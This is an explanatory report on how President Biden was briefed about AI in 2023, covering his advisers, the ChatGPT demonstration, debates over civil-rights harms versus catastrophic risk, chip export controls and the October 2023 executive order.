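# How President Biden Was Briefed on AI Risk in 2023: Advisers, Expert Meetings and Competing Concerns

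## Who advised President Biden on AI in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, while Joe Biden was president of the United States. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or other content. AI had been a specialist subject, but within months ChatGPT's popularity made it one that a president had to understand. Over the following year, Biden learned about AI from a few aides, a council of outside scientists, the heads of the leading companies and several groups of invited experts. On 30 October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110 (the October order), his administration's main act of AI policy. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

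The people who spoke to Biden about AI had different concerns. Biden said some of them feared that AI could overtake human thinking. Others came to discuss biased software, phone calls with cloned voices, disinformation or lost jobs. It is hard to establish how much attention he gave each concern, because reporters were often kept out of the meetings and usually heard only the first few minutes of the others.

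### The offices around the president

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the president's in-house source of scientific advice. Congress charged its director, whom the Senate must confirm, with advising on the technical side of issues that need "attention at the highest level of Government", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*. Arati Prabhakar, an engineer who had earlier run the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, held the post in 2023 and was also Biden's science adviser. She was also an Assistant to the President, the top rank for White House staff, which not every OSTP director has held. An Associated Press report in Fortune described her as Cabinet-ranked. She seems to have had easy access to Biden. In *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, Biden (2023) opened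 a September meeting and mentioned twice that the two of them had talked that morning, about public health.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of outside scientists and executives that OSTP supports. Prabhakar chaired it with Frances Arnold, a chemist at Caltech, and Maria Zuber, a geophysicist at MIT. The minutes of PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023) list 28 members at a session on 30 March, five days before the council met Biden. They included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Phil Venables of Google, and Lisa Su and William Dally from the chip companies AMD and Nvidia, so the industry had people on the council as well as sending its own delegations. The council could speak to Biden in person, but only when he called it in. In a Congressional Research Service report, Emily Blevins (2023)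 listed PCAST's "stature and influence" among the matters Congress might want to examine.

The White House chief of staff's office manages the president's time and much of what reaches his desk. Jeff Zients became chief of staff in February 2023, with Bruce Reed as a deputy. By that spring, according to Jeremy Diamond's June CNN report, *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, senior officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week under the office's direction. AI also came up regularly at the Saturday strategy sessions of Biden's most senior advisers. *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023), a White House round-up of press coverage, quotes an official who described Zients as overseeing a process to "rapidly develop decisive actions". The people coordinating the work on AI therefore saw Biden routinely, which probably mattered as much as any expert's single hour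 with him.

The National Security Council staff coordinates defense, diplomacy and intelligence for the president. Its head, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan, held the same staff rank as Prabhakar and Zients. In mid-2023, Diamond reported, Sullivan's team was working on AI's cybersecurity risks and on common international norms with the G7, a group of large industrial democracies.

Of Biden's AI advisers, the National AI Advisory Committee had the least direct access to him, even though the law requires it to advise the president. The statute also directs it to advise the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal AI research (GovInfo). The secretary of commerce chooses the members, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the first 27 in April 2022. Their first annual report proposed 14 objectives and 24 actions (NAIAC, 2024). Such written advice passes through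 staff, and the committee did not attend any of the meetings in the table below as a body.

The White House (2023) summary of a meeting with company heads on 4 May gives a fair idea of who had standing access to Biden. Eight of the officials present were Assistants to the President. Four of them were Prabhakar, Zients, Reed and Sullivan. The others were Mike Donilon, a senior adviser; Susan Rice, who ran domestic policy; Lael Brainard, who ran economic policy; and Stuart Delery, the White House counsel. Any of the eight could have raised AI with Biden, and most had portfolios with little connection to computing.

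### AI policy before ChatGPT

The White House's main text on AI before ChatGPT was the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. OSTP's launch post (2022) appeared on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before the chatbot. The National Law Review described the Blueprint as a non-binding set of guidelines. It has five principles:

- Safe and effective systems. Developers should test a system before release, monitor it afterward, and be prepared to withhold or withdraw it.
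- Protection from algorithmic discrimination. Designers should look for unequal results across groups, correct them, and publish an independent assessment where possible.
- Data privacy. Developers should collect only the data they strictly need, and people should have a say in its use.
- Notice and explanation. People should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
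- Human alternatives. People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put an error right.

OSTP applied these principles to any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. Even a crude scoring formula that kept someone from getting a loan would qualify. The test lists "safety" among the services to which people should have access, alongside health care and government benefits. None of the five principles mentions weapons or a system that escapes its operators' control. Still, the demand for testing before release is general enough to apply to catastrophic risks, and Biden kept returning to it. In *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), on 4 April, Biden cited the Blueprint and then told reporters that companies must make sure their products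 are safe before making them public.

Biden gave part of this agenda legal force on 16 February 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14091, which the White House published as *Executive Order on Further Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities* (2023). Most of it concerns federal programs in general, from rural development to procurement. On AI, Biden instructed agencies to design, buy and use automated systems "in a manner that advances equity". He also told them to consider both consulting their civil-rights offices on such decisions and protecting the public from algorithmic discrimination. The order defines this as automated systems contributing to unjustified different treatment, or to impacts that disfavor people, on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The definition closely follows the Blueprint's wording but adds limited English proficiency as a ground.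 The order bound federal agencies, not companies, and gave nobody a right to sue. Data & Society's *A New Executive Order Ties Equity in AI* (2023), a commentary from a research institute, nonetheless welcomed the direct link Biden drew between racial inequality, civil rights and automated decisions.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, published the broader AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The framework divides their work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists harmful bias alongside reliability, safety, security, transparency and privacy. On 30 March, Prabhakar announced a resource center to support it (Ambrose, 2023, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*).

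The policy that Biden's advisers inherited was mainly about rights. When Vice President Kamala Harris looked back on the Blueprint a year later, at the signing recorded in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (Biden, 2023), she named the dangers of "algorithmic discrimination, data privacy violations, and deep fakes". The inherited policy also included the NIST framework and the Commerce Department's October 2022 restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, which were imposed on national-security grounds. AI was a minor subject at that stage, and several people who had advised the White House told Diamond that they had worried about how little attention it was getting.

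### Catastrophic risk and civil-rights harms

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass harm, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. For example, a terrorist could misuse a chatbot to get working instructions for a biological weapon. Extinction risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out.

Civil-rights harms are the discrimination and loss of rights that automated systems cause in policing, hiring, housing, credit, health care and benefits. Boak and O'Brien's Associated Press report *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (2023) gives the example of facial recognition, which works less reliably for some racial groups and has contributed to mistaken arrests.

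A mistaken arrest can be documented with a date, a victim and often a court file. There was no example of a pandemic that AI had helped to start, so anyone who warned Biden of one had to argue from what AI systems might soon be able to do. Fraud, disinformation and job losses, which also took up a good deal of the president's time, did not fit neatly into either category, documented or predicted harm.

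Two public appeals brought catastrophic risk into the news that spring. In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had both attended the White House meeting of 4 May.

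### When Biden himself heard about AI

In most of the meetings with a public record, Biden spoke for a few minutes in front of reporters, and the discussion began after they left. The transcript of 4 April stops just before the science council's discussion. At the San Francisco meeting of 20 June, Biden (2023) ended *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* by asking the press to leave. Gangitano (2023), the pool reporter that day, noted in *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023* that the press was out of the room at 1:17 p.m., four minutes after Biden began, and that the motorcade left the hotel at 2:50. That leaves up to about an hour and a half of discussion without a public transcript.

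For meetings that reporters did not attend, the evidence comes from officials who chose to describe them afterward. Diamond's account of the ChatGPT demonstration and Boak and O'Brien's account of the final review both appear to rest on White House staff, who had an interest in showing an engaged president. These accounts are good evidence that the meetings took place and of what they covered, but weaker evidence of what influenced Biden. For 4 May, there is the official summary and a little of what Biden himself said to the company heads, in a video that Fox News noted was on his Twitter account.

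The dates of two meetings, one with AI scientists and one of the Cabinet, are uncertain. On 1 June, Biden (2023) said in *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office, after first saying twelve. He gave no names or date. He cannot have meant the eight experts in San Francisco, because he met them almost three weeks later. He may have been misremembering the April session of the science council, although that was a larger body and it met in the State Dining Room. On 2 October, Biden (2023) said in *Remarks Prior to a Cabinet Meeting* that the Cabinet had discussed AI at its "last meeting", which was probably the one on 6 June. The subject index to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks in a Cabinet Meeting and an Exchange With Reporters* (2023) has no entry for AI, so any discussion that day presumably came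 after the press had left. Boak and O'Brien also count two Cabinet meetings on AI, and two of the science council.

On 21 July Biden appeared with the leaders of seven companies to announce the companies' voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Rev's *President Biden Delivers Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Transcript* (2023) records his remarks, but he spoke more than he listened at that event.

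| Date in 2023 | Occasion | Access | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | Aides demonstrate ChatGPT in the Oval Office | Closed | Diamond's report |
| 4 April | PCAST, White House | Partly open | Transcript of Biden's opening remarks |
| 4 May | Biden drops by a meeting of four company heads with Harris and senior officials | Closed | White House summary with attendance list; video clip |
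| Before 1 June, date unknown | Eight AI scientists, Oval Office | Closed | A passing remark by Biden |
| 6 June (probable) | Cabinet meeting | Partly open | Office of the Federal Register entry for the public remarks, with no mention of AI in its index |
| 20 June | Eight outside experts, San Francisco | Partly open | Transcript of Biden's opening remarks; Gangitano's notes and attendance list; participants' later comments |
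| 21 July | Leaders of seven AI companies, White House | Open | Rev's transcript of the public remarks |
| 27 September | PCAST, San Francisco | Partly open | Transcript of Biden's opening remarks |
| 2 October | Cabinet meeting | Partly open | Transcript of Biden's opening remarks |
| 26 October | Final review of the October order, Oval Office | Closed | Boak and O'Brien's report |

Much of what Biden heard about AI has no recorded date. In September he said that almost every foreign leader he had met on his last two trips abroad had wanted to talk about AI, and his senior aides could raise it on any working day.

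## What did Arati Prabhakar, Bruce Reed and Jeff Zients show and tell the president?

In late March or early April 2023, Arati Prabhakar took a laptop into the Oval Office and showed Biden what ChatGPT could do. Officials later described the session to several reporters, so it is one of the better-documented private briefings Biden had on AI.

### The ChatGPT demonstration

Prabhakar gave the fullest account in a 2024 interview with Steven Levy of WIRED, which the newsletter Ben's Bites reproduced. She and her colleagues wanted a subject that would interest Biden, so they built the demonstration around New Jersey v. Delaware, a lawsuit that he had just talked about and that Prabhakar had never heard of. He had brought it up on 21 March, when he presented the National Medal of Arts to Bruce Springsteen, who comes from New Jersey. In *Remarks on Presenting the National Medal of Arts and the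 National Humanities Medal* (Biden, 2023), he told Springsteen that the case had given Delaware the Delaware River up to the high-water mark on the New Jersey side, and joked that, for all he knew, he could claim Springsteen for Delaware too.

They first asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, and the answer began "OK, kiddo". Next they asked for a legal brief like one a lawyer would file with the Supreme Court, and got a formal legal analysis. Then they asked for a song about the case in Springsteen's style. They also used AI to make a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, sitting behind the president's desk.

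Diamond also reported that an aide typed the prompts and that Zients and Reed were in the room with Prabhakar. In Diamond's account, the meeting also covered AI's effects on cybersecurity and jobs, and by the end Biden had reminded his aides that AI should be a top priority. A White House official told Landers and Barr (*How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, 2023) that Biden also saw an AI-generated image of himself and deepfake videos that showed him doing or saying things he never had.

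The accounts differ slightly on who asked ChatGPT the questions. Quartz, retelling the WIRED interview, wrote that Biden himself asked about the lawsuit. But Prabhakar had said only "we", and Diamond wrote much closer to the event, so an aide probably did the typing.

The demonstration turned one obscure dispute into a children's explanation, a legal filing and a rock song, and Biden could see that a fluent, official-sounding document no longer proved that an expert had written it. Prabhakar told Levy that the session also let them get "under the hood". She described the models as computer systems that people train on data and then use to make statistical predictions. Biden's reaction, she said, was "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." According to *Arati Prabhakar*, a short magazine profile from 2024, he then immediately asked how people would use it.

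The format suited Biden. In the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of Bruce Reed* (2025), Reed said that Biden valued aides who could explain a policy in plain English. He would tell an aide to phone their mother, read her the proposal, and let him know whether she understood it. He also questioned staff until he found the limits of their knowledge, to judge whether to trust their advice. Reed was speaking to a committee investigating Biden's alleged mental decline, so he had a strong reason to describe a sharp and demanding president. But Prabhakar had described similar behavior two years earlier in an Associated Press interview, which Fortune published as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming 'fast'*. She said that in their talks about AI, Biden focused on what it was and how people were using it, then "immediately" turned to the consequences.

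None of the accounts explains what Biden heard about cybersecurity and jobs. The best clue is *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (Prabhakar, 2023), which she gave to a House subcommittee in September. She said that AI that writes code would mean faster, more effective software but also faster, more effective cyberattacks, and that AI could create some jobs and eliminate others. She may well have made the same points in the spring. Nobody who described the demonstration mentioned biological weapons, loss of control or extinction. The accounts are short, so this is only weak evidence that these subjects did not come up, but they were evidently not what officials most wanted to publicize.

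### March or April?

Levy dates the demonstration to "one day in March 2023", and Diamond puts it in early April. Biden made his joke at the medal ceremony in the late afternoon of 21 March, so a March demonstration must have followed in the last ten days of the month. The two dates could be only a few days apart.

The evidence favors April over March. Diamond published his account within three months of the event, while Levy's appeared more than a year after it. The White House official who spoke to Landers and Barr also described an April lesson. The magazine profile and Levy's own account both place the demonstration six months before the October order, which points to April. Levy mentions March only in his introduction, not in anything he quotes from Prabhakar. She did say that Biden had "just" been at the ceremony, which fits late March a little better, but people use the word loosely.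 The demonstration cannot have been much later than April, since Business Insider mentioned Biden's "supposed ChatGPT experimentation" when it covered the company heads' visit on 4 May.

Both dates could also be right, since officials may have described two sessions as one. Prabhakar spoke of "demonstrations", in the plural, and only Landers and Barr mention the deepfake videos.

The president's daily diary, an official log of his movements and meetings, would probably show whether Biden had tried ChatGPT before he met his science advisers on 4 April. The history saved in the ChatGPT account that the aide used might also show this. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting Biden's records in January 2030, five years after he left office.

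### How Prabhakar described the risks

Prabhakar said in August 2023 that she had talked with Biden about AI several times. Almost nothing about those conversations is public except the demonstration. Her interviews, testimony and speeches are the best guide to what she was telling him, although officials speak more carefully to Congress than to the president in private.

In the August interview, the Associated Press asked Prabhakar which uses of AI concerned her. She began with the risk that someone could coax a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, since people routinely get past its guardrails, the limits developers place on what it will answer. She called this kind of danger "big and obvious" and spent more time on harms that were harder to see. AI systems can absorb bias from the human data they learn from, and the inappropriate use of facial recognition had led to wrongful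 arrests of Black people. On privacy, she said that pieces of data that reveal little separately can reveal a great deal when combined.

Prabhakar also compared AI to medicine. She said she took a pill every day without being able to predict exactly how it would act on her cells, and that she could do so because clinical trials had made drugs safe enough. Before trials, a salesman could sell a powder that might cure or kill you. She said AI needed to go through the same change. The comparison works well for a biased hiring program or a chatbot that gives out weapon recipes, since testers can look for both problems before release. It is less reassuring for a system that might escape its operators' control, because a clinical trial is tolerable when the harm is confined to a limited number of patients and doctors can stop it.

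A month later, in the September testimony, Prabhakar sorted the risks into four categories:

- Information integrity and fraud. People can use realistic fake content to deceive individuals, manipulate financial markets, and defraud consumers and older people. Fakes can also lead people to doubt genuine evidence, such as a video shown in court.
- Safety and security. Present dangers include crashes of automated vehicles and battlefield errors. Better AI could make it easier to attack critical infrastructure or develop new biological threats.
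- Privacy and civil rights. Organizations had already used AI in ways that led to less accurate diagnoses for Black people and higher mortgage rates for Hispanic people.
- Jobs and the economy. Besides replacing some workers, AI could harm creators whose work it learns from, and dominant companies could shut out smaller competitors.

She gave the four groups of risks about equal space, from roughly 75 words for safety and security to 100 for jobs and the economy. Catastrophic risk took up one sentence, about a tenth of the passage. The following year, Levy asked her which issues had engaged Biden most after the demonstration. She did not choose one. She replied that the main change was in his sense of urgency, then listed the same four groups in the same order.

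On 14 November, two weeks after Biden signed the October order, Prabhakar spoke at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute. In her prepared remarks, published with *The Future of AI Governance* (Cuéllar and Prabhakar, 2023), she broadened the word "catastrophic" to include harms that build up over years or decades. She argued that a catastrophe such as an AI-enabled biological attack or a large cyberattack on infrastructure could unfold in weeks or months, while distorted information could take years to destroy people's trust in one another and in the idea of truth. Discrimination could do its damage over decades, as parents missed out on jobs and mortgages and their children's prospects worsened.

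This view has some merit, because harm that builds up slowly across millions of households can be enormous, and Prabhakar could point to cases that had already happened. But nobody can reverse a pandemic the way a court or regulator can order a bank to fix a biased lending system. In her remarks, she offered no way to weigh one kind of catastrophe against another. If fraud, prejudice and germ warfare are all called catastrophic, the label does not help a president decide which to deal with first. Given her even-handed testimony in September, she may not have wanted him to rank them.

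Her Carnegie remarks were strongest on misuse. She warned that capable AI was getting cheap. The company MosaicML had spent $450,000 training a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had cost more than $4 million. People could adapt freely available models to a specialized task for as little as $100. Users had also broken many of the guardrails on AI systems within days or weeks of release. As a result, dangerous capabilities would reach many people. She also insisted that people were responsible for AI's effects, because people chose what to build, what data to use, and what to connect the system to. That view accounts for terrorists and careless companies better than it accounts for an AI system that acts against the wishes of everyone involved.

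### What she said about extinction

Prabhakar did not mention extinction in the August interview, the September testimony or the prepared remarks at Carnegie. Levy's introduction to the WIRED interview could suggest otherwise, because he lists human extinction, "in the view of some", among the possible downsides of AI and then writes that someone had to demonstrate "that" to the president. The phrase is Levy's, and Prabhakar did not repeat it in the interview.

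In a June 2024 interview with The Verge, *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'* (2024), Prabhakar was asked whether she accepted the argument that AI companies, left unregulated, were on a path to the end of humanity. It struck her as ironic that people could say the world was ending and conclude that they therefore had to be the ones driving. She thought the whole conversation about safety was "garbled", because one person meant biased algorithms, another meant misinformation, and a third meant new weapons. "We're not philosophers", she said, and she pointed to devastating harms that were already happening, such as fake sexual images that people were using to ruin the lives of women and girls.

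She evaded the question, never saying whether she thought extinction was possible, but her answer made her priorities clear enough. The White House was acting on them at the time. A month earlier, *The White House is pleading with Big Tech* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) had described its campaign, in which officials asked payment processors, online platforms and device makers each to do what they could to slow the spread of the images, since legislation would take time.

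Prabhakar also had practical doubts about the remedies that people worried about extinction tend to favor. She told The Verge that controlling AI models was nothing like controlling nuclear material, because a model is software, a collection of numbers called weights. The same tools that might help someone design a biological weapon would be needed to solve hard problems in cancer. She preferred to regulate what people did with AI. She came closest to discussing loss of control when she warned that connecting models to systems that act in the world, such as a self-driving car or a missile, was "a very different dimension of risk".

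She gave this interview eight months after the October order, so it is not direct evidence of what she told Biden in 2023. But it fits everything she said publicly that year, as well as the position of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). NAIAC's October statement, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), warned that arguments about existential risk, which includes extinction, should not detract from the need to deal with AI's existing risks or crowd out discussion of its benefits. Prabhakar would have told Biden about biological threats and cyberattacks together with mortgages and wrongful arrests. If he heard a serious case that AI could end humanity, it probably came from someone else.

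### The process in Zients's office

Zients's main contribution was to speed up the work. He told Diamond in June 2023 that officials could not take years to understand AI. They had to "measure time in weeks", or the technology would leapfrog whatever they did. He attributed the urgency to Biden, who, he told Boak and O'Brien, had said to him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." One official described Zients to Diamond as an "accelerator", and several others credited him with the faster pace. His office ran meetings two or three times a week on misinformation, cybersecurity, economic change and equity.

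Much of this work was legal. Officials listed the regulations that the government could already apply to AI and looked for gaps that new rules would have to fill. They needed the list because an executive order creates no new law. As Prabhakar explained to The Verge, a president uses one to direct agencies to act under the powers they already have. Officials accepted that some problems, including aspects of the core technology, would need legislation from Congress. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, was preparing guidance on how the government itself should use and buy AI. The government is such a large customer that companies might change their products to suit it.

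This way of working probably favored concerns that existing law already covered. Fraud was already illegal, as was discrimination in hiring and lending. In April 2023 four federal enforcement bodies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, had reminded companies that using AI did not excuse them from the law. An official searching the inventory for a way to address a biased hiring program would have found a statute and an agency ready to enforce it, but no agency had the job of checking whether a new AI model could help make a pathogen. To make developers of the most powerful systems share their test results, Biden eventually had to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he associated with wartime mobilization and the rush to produce COVID vaccines.

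The usual comparison was with social media. Senior officials told Diamond they were conscious of Washington's failure to regulate it early. According to Boak and O'Brien, Biden thought the government had acted too late and that social media was now affecting young Americans' mental health. In a 4 April video quoted by Business Insider, he said social media had shown the harm powerful technologies could do without safeguards. When he signed the October order, he said AI was making social media more addictive by using teenagers' personal data to work out what would keep them on their devices.

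The comparison could support almost any concern about AI. Someone worried about biological weapons could use it to argue for acting before the first attack, and a civil-rights lawyer could use it to argue against trusting companies to police themselves. But it drew attention to children, privacy and addiction, where the damage was already familiar to parents. It also gave Biden a reason to hurry that didn't depend on forecasts of what AI would become.

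How fast Biden wanted to move is less certain. Zients told Landers and Barr that Biden had directed his team "to move fast and pull every lever". In the same article, a White House official said Biden had told his advisers to take the time they needed because the policy was so important. The officials may have been describing different stages of the work, or emphasizing whatever suited the question.

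Reed's 2025 interview with the House Oversight Committee gives an idea of how work like this reached the president. Under Zients, the senior staff met in the chief of staff's office at around eight each morning, and there were usually several policy meetings there later in the day. Some mornings Biden's calendar had a slot known as a "hold-for-Jeff", when a handful of advisers came in to discuss whatever was most urgent, often in the Treaty Room, Biden's office in the White House residence. Formal decisions went into his "decision book", a binder of memos on matters such as executive orders and appointments, and he would accept, reject or amend his staff's recommendations. Biden disliked big meetings, and Reed said that if he found ten chairs in front of his desk, he would ask whether anybody was still working.

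### Obama's advice

Former president Barack Obama also advised Biden on AI. A White House official told Landers and Barr that the two men discussed it over lunch in June 2023 and talked regularly. Obama had followed AI since at least 2016, when his White House published a report on it. Zients said Obama's advice had been "critical" to the administration's strategy.

Aides went further and said that Obama had helped draft the policy, but the activities they described sound more like lobbying for it. He met leaders of the AI industry and pressed them on national security, bias and discrimination. He discussed regulation with congressional leaders, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader. He also consulted academics and civil-society groups and passed on what he learned. Nobody in the article credits him with a particular provision of the October order or describes what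 he said to Biden at lunch.

Obama's concerns covered both security and civil rights, so he probably reinforced the broad approach that Biden was already getting from Prabhakar. He also drew the same lesson from social media, whose problems had developed partly during his eight years as president. The Verge's interviewer, who spoke to him when the order came out, recalled him saying that the country must not make the same mess of AI.

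### Reed and voice cloning

Reed told Boak and O'Brien in October 2023 that Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had seen that AI could write bad poetry, which may have been a reference to the Springsteen song. Reed spoke most strongly about voice cloning, which he called "incredible and terrifying". A voice-cloning program uses a short recording to learn what makes a person's voice recognizable, then produces speech in that voice saying anything the operator wants. Reed said that three seconds of recording were enough, which is shorter than most people's voicemail greetings.

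According to Boak and O'Brien, Biden was especially worried that older Americans might lose money to scammers who sounded like their relatives on the phone. The possibility of fake images and sounds also led him to prioritize labeling AI-generated content.

Biden's own remarks support Reed on this point, although Reed was talking to reporters just before the order came out and had good reason to pick examples that voters would understand. At the signing ceremony, Biden had started to explain the three-second recordings when he broke off to say that he had watched a fake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" He then said that a cloned voice could fool your family, and corrected himself to say that it could fool you. He seems to have been remembering an experience of his own, and he described nothing comparable when he turned to chemical, biological or nuclear risks in the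 same speech.

This danger probably stuck with Biden because his aides could play him a fake instead of asking him to trust a forecast or follow a technical argument. He was also 80, which put him in the age group he was worried about.

Biden's proposed remedy would not fully solve the problem he had described. He told the audience that the Commerce Department would help develop standards for watermarks, which are signals embedded in AI-generated content to identify it. He said that when your loved ones heard your voice on the phone, they would know it was really you. Watermarks cannot guarantee this, because a scammer can choose software that does not add them, and a person answering an ordinary phone call has no way to check for them. At a December conference covered by Fortune (2023), Prabhakar described a complementary approach in which the government would mark its own images and videos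 so that citizens could tell they were authentic. That could expose a fake presidential address, but it would not help someone who receives a call from a faked voice.

Reed also told Boak and O'Brien that a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about. Still, Reed's later career suggests that he was most interested in harms to ordinary users, especially children. He left the White House at the end of Biden's term and is now Head of AI at Common Sense Media, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*. Common Sense is a nonprofit that works on children's safety online. Its founder, Jim Steyer, was one of the eight experts who met Biden in San Francisco in June 2023.

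Reed's 2025 job with Common Sense does not show that the group influenced him in 2023. Biden was already talking about the harm done by social media in April 2023, well before he met Steyer in San Francisco. Reed also worked on more than consumer issues. Creative Collaboration's *Kids and AI* (2025) credits him with leading the effort to get voluntary commitments from AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. But his daily work with Biden was on domestic and economic policy, and he told the House Oversight Committee that he "didn't do national security meetings", so Biden would have had to hear about AI's military and intelligence uses from others.

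## What did Ben Buchanan and the national security staff add?

Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity specialist who worked in the White House throughout Biden's term, is the best public source on how Biden's national security staff thought about AI. He helped design the 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, then became special adviser for AI in June 2023. Nearly all his interviews date from 2024 or later, so they are better evidence of how he reasoned than of what he told Biden in 2023.

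### From Georgetown to the White House

Buchanan was writing about AI policy by about 2016, while at Harvard's Belfer Center. He later became a professor at Georgetown University and ran the CyberAI project at its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, took a senior White House post in March 2021 and hired Buchanan. Buchanan became director for technology and national security on the National Security Council staff, according to *Ben Buchanan*, a short biography from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

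Sources differ on Buchanan's position in 2023. The host of the Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview*, a June 2024 podcast, said he became special adviser in June 2023, and Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) gives the same month. But OSTP's (2023) staff list of 2 October describes him as its assistant director for cybersecurity and AI. He probably held both jobs at once, since the introduction to The Cipher Brief's interview *White House Top AI Advisor on Disinformation, China Threats*, from about March 2024, mentions both. By the end of that year he was in the chief of staff's office. So when Biden signed the October order, Buchanan was also working on domestic policy, alongside the people who had shown the president ChatGPT.

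### Why computing power mattered

In the summer of 2020, when many people were calling data the new oil, Buchanan argued in the Foreign Affairs article "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong" that the United States should pay more attention to computing power. He later explained his reasoning in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a December event at the think tank, and in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast recorded in late 2025.

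Buchanan started from the observation that more computing power makes better models. Developers train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. In 2020 Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of whom later founded Anthropic, published "scaling laws" showing that a language model's prediction error fell smoothly as its developers used more computing power, by roughly a tenth for each tenfold increase. OpenAI announced GPT-3 that May, and Buchanan took it as further evidence that large investments would produce large gains in ability.

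Buchanan thought that if models kept improving, they would change how countries hack and spy on one another, and the country with the best models would gain an advantage. He could not prove this when he arrived at the White House in 2021, but he told ChinaTalk that it was a hypothesis he considered sound. The scaling laws did not settle the matter, because nobody can infer from a lower average error whether a model can break into a power company's network.

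Computing power is also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. People can copy data and algorithms over the internet, but an advanced chip is a physical object, and very few companies can make one. American firms design the leading AI chips, and the factories and specialized machines that produce them are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Buchanan told CSIS that this gave the United States an extraordinarily strong position. Computing power can be measured, too, since officials can count the chips in a shipment and a developer can estimate how many calculations it took to train a model.

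### The chip controls of October 2022

Buchanan was one of a small group on the White House staff who held these views. He named the others as Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. They took their case to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, while the White House was preoccupied with COVID, Afghanistan and then Ukraine. Buchanan said Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope".

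It took them until late 2022 to get a policy through the government. In one meeting, someone told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but the people in the room were dealing with practice. Buchanan came to think that some of the delay was justified, because the government was about to cut a huge country off from an important technology and take business from Nvidia, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

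In a September 2022 speech, Sullivan said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including computing. The speech laid the groundwork for the Commerce Department's 7 October restrictions on sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

The official justification was mostly that China was using American chips to modernize its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan for CSIS, asked him whether the White House had also foreseen the large general-purpose models that were about to appear. Speaking only for himself, Buchanan said he had long been convinced that such models would matter for national security, and that computing power would matter for the models. But he thought the facts about China's military were enough to justify the policy, and he later told ChinaTalk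 that nobody needed to believe in artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) to support it. The controls are therefore good evidence of what Buchanan and a few colleagues expected from AI, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the government shared those expectations.

The controls had gaps. Buchanan said that, if he could do it again, he would set the technical limits differently and restrict high-bandwidth memory earlier. This component feeds data to AI chips, and the government did not restrict it until December 2024. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, pointed out that China's imports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan replied that a near-total ban on such equipment would have been the more aggressive option. The United States had instead negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, which later imposed their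 own restrictions. He also said the best objection, which he had never heard anyone make, was that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had too little money to enforce the rules.

Biden took part in this decision. Buchanan told CSIS that the president and Sullivan deserved credit for hearing out "a bunch of tech folks" and getting into the details before ChatGPT was released. So Biden had almost certainly heard an argument about AI and national security months before Prabhakar brought her laptop into the Oval Office. Nobody has said publicly how much of that argument concerned AI and how much concerned Chinese weapons, or whether Buchanan made it to Biden in person.

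### From chips to the largest models

Officials could use the same reasoning to decide which AI models to worry about. If ability grows with computing power, the models that take the most computing to train will usually be the most capable, and officials can identify them before anyone has tested them. The October order therefore based its reporting thresholds on the number of calculations used in training.

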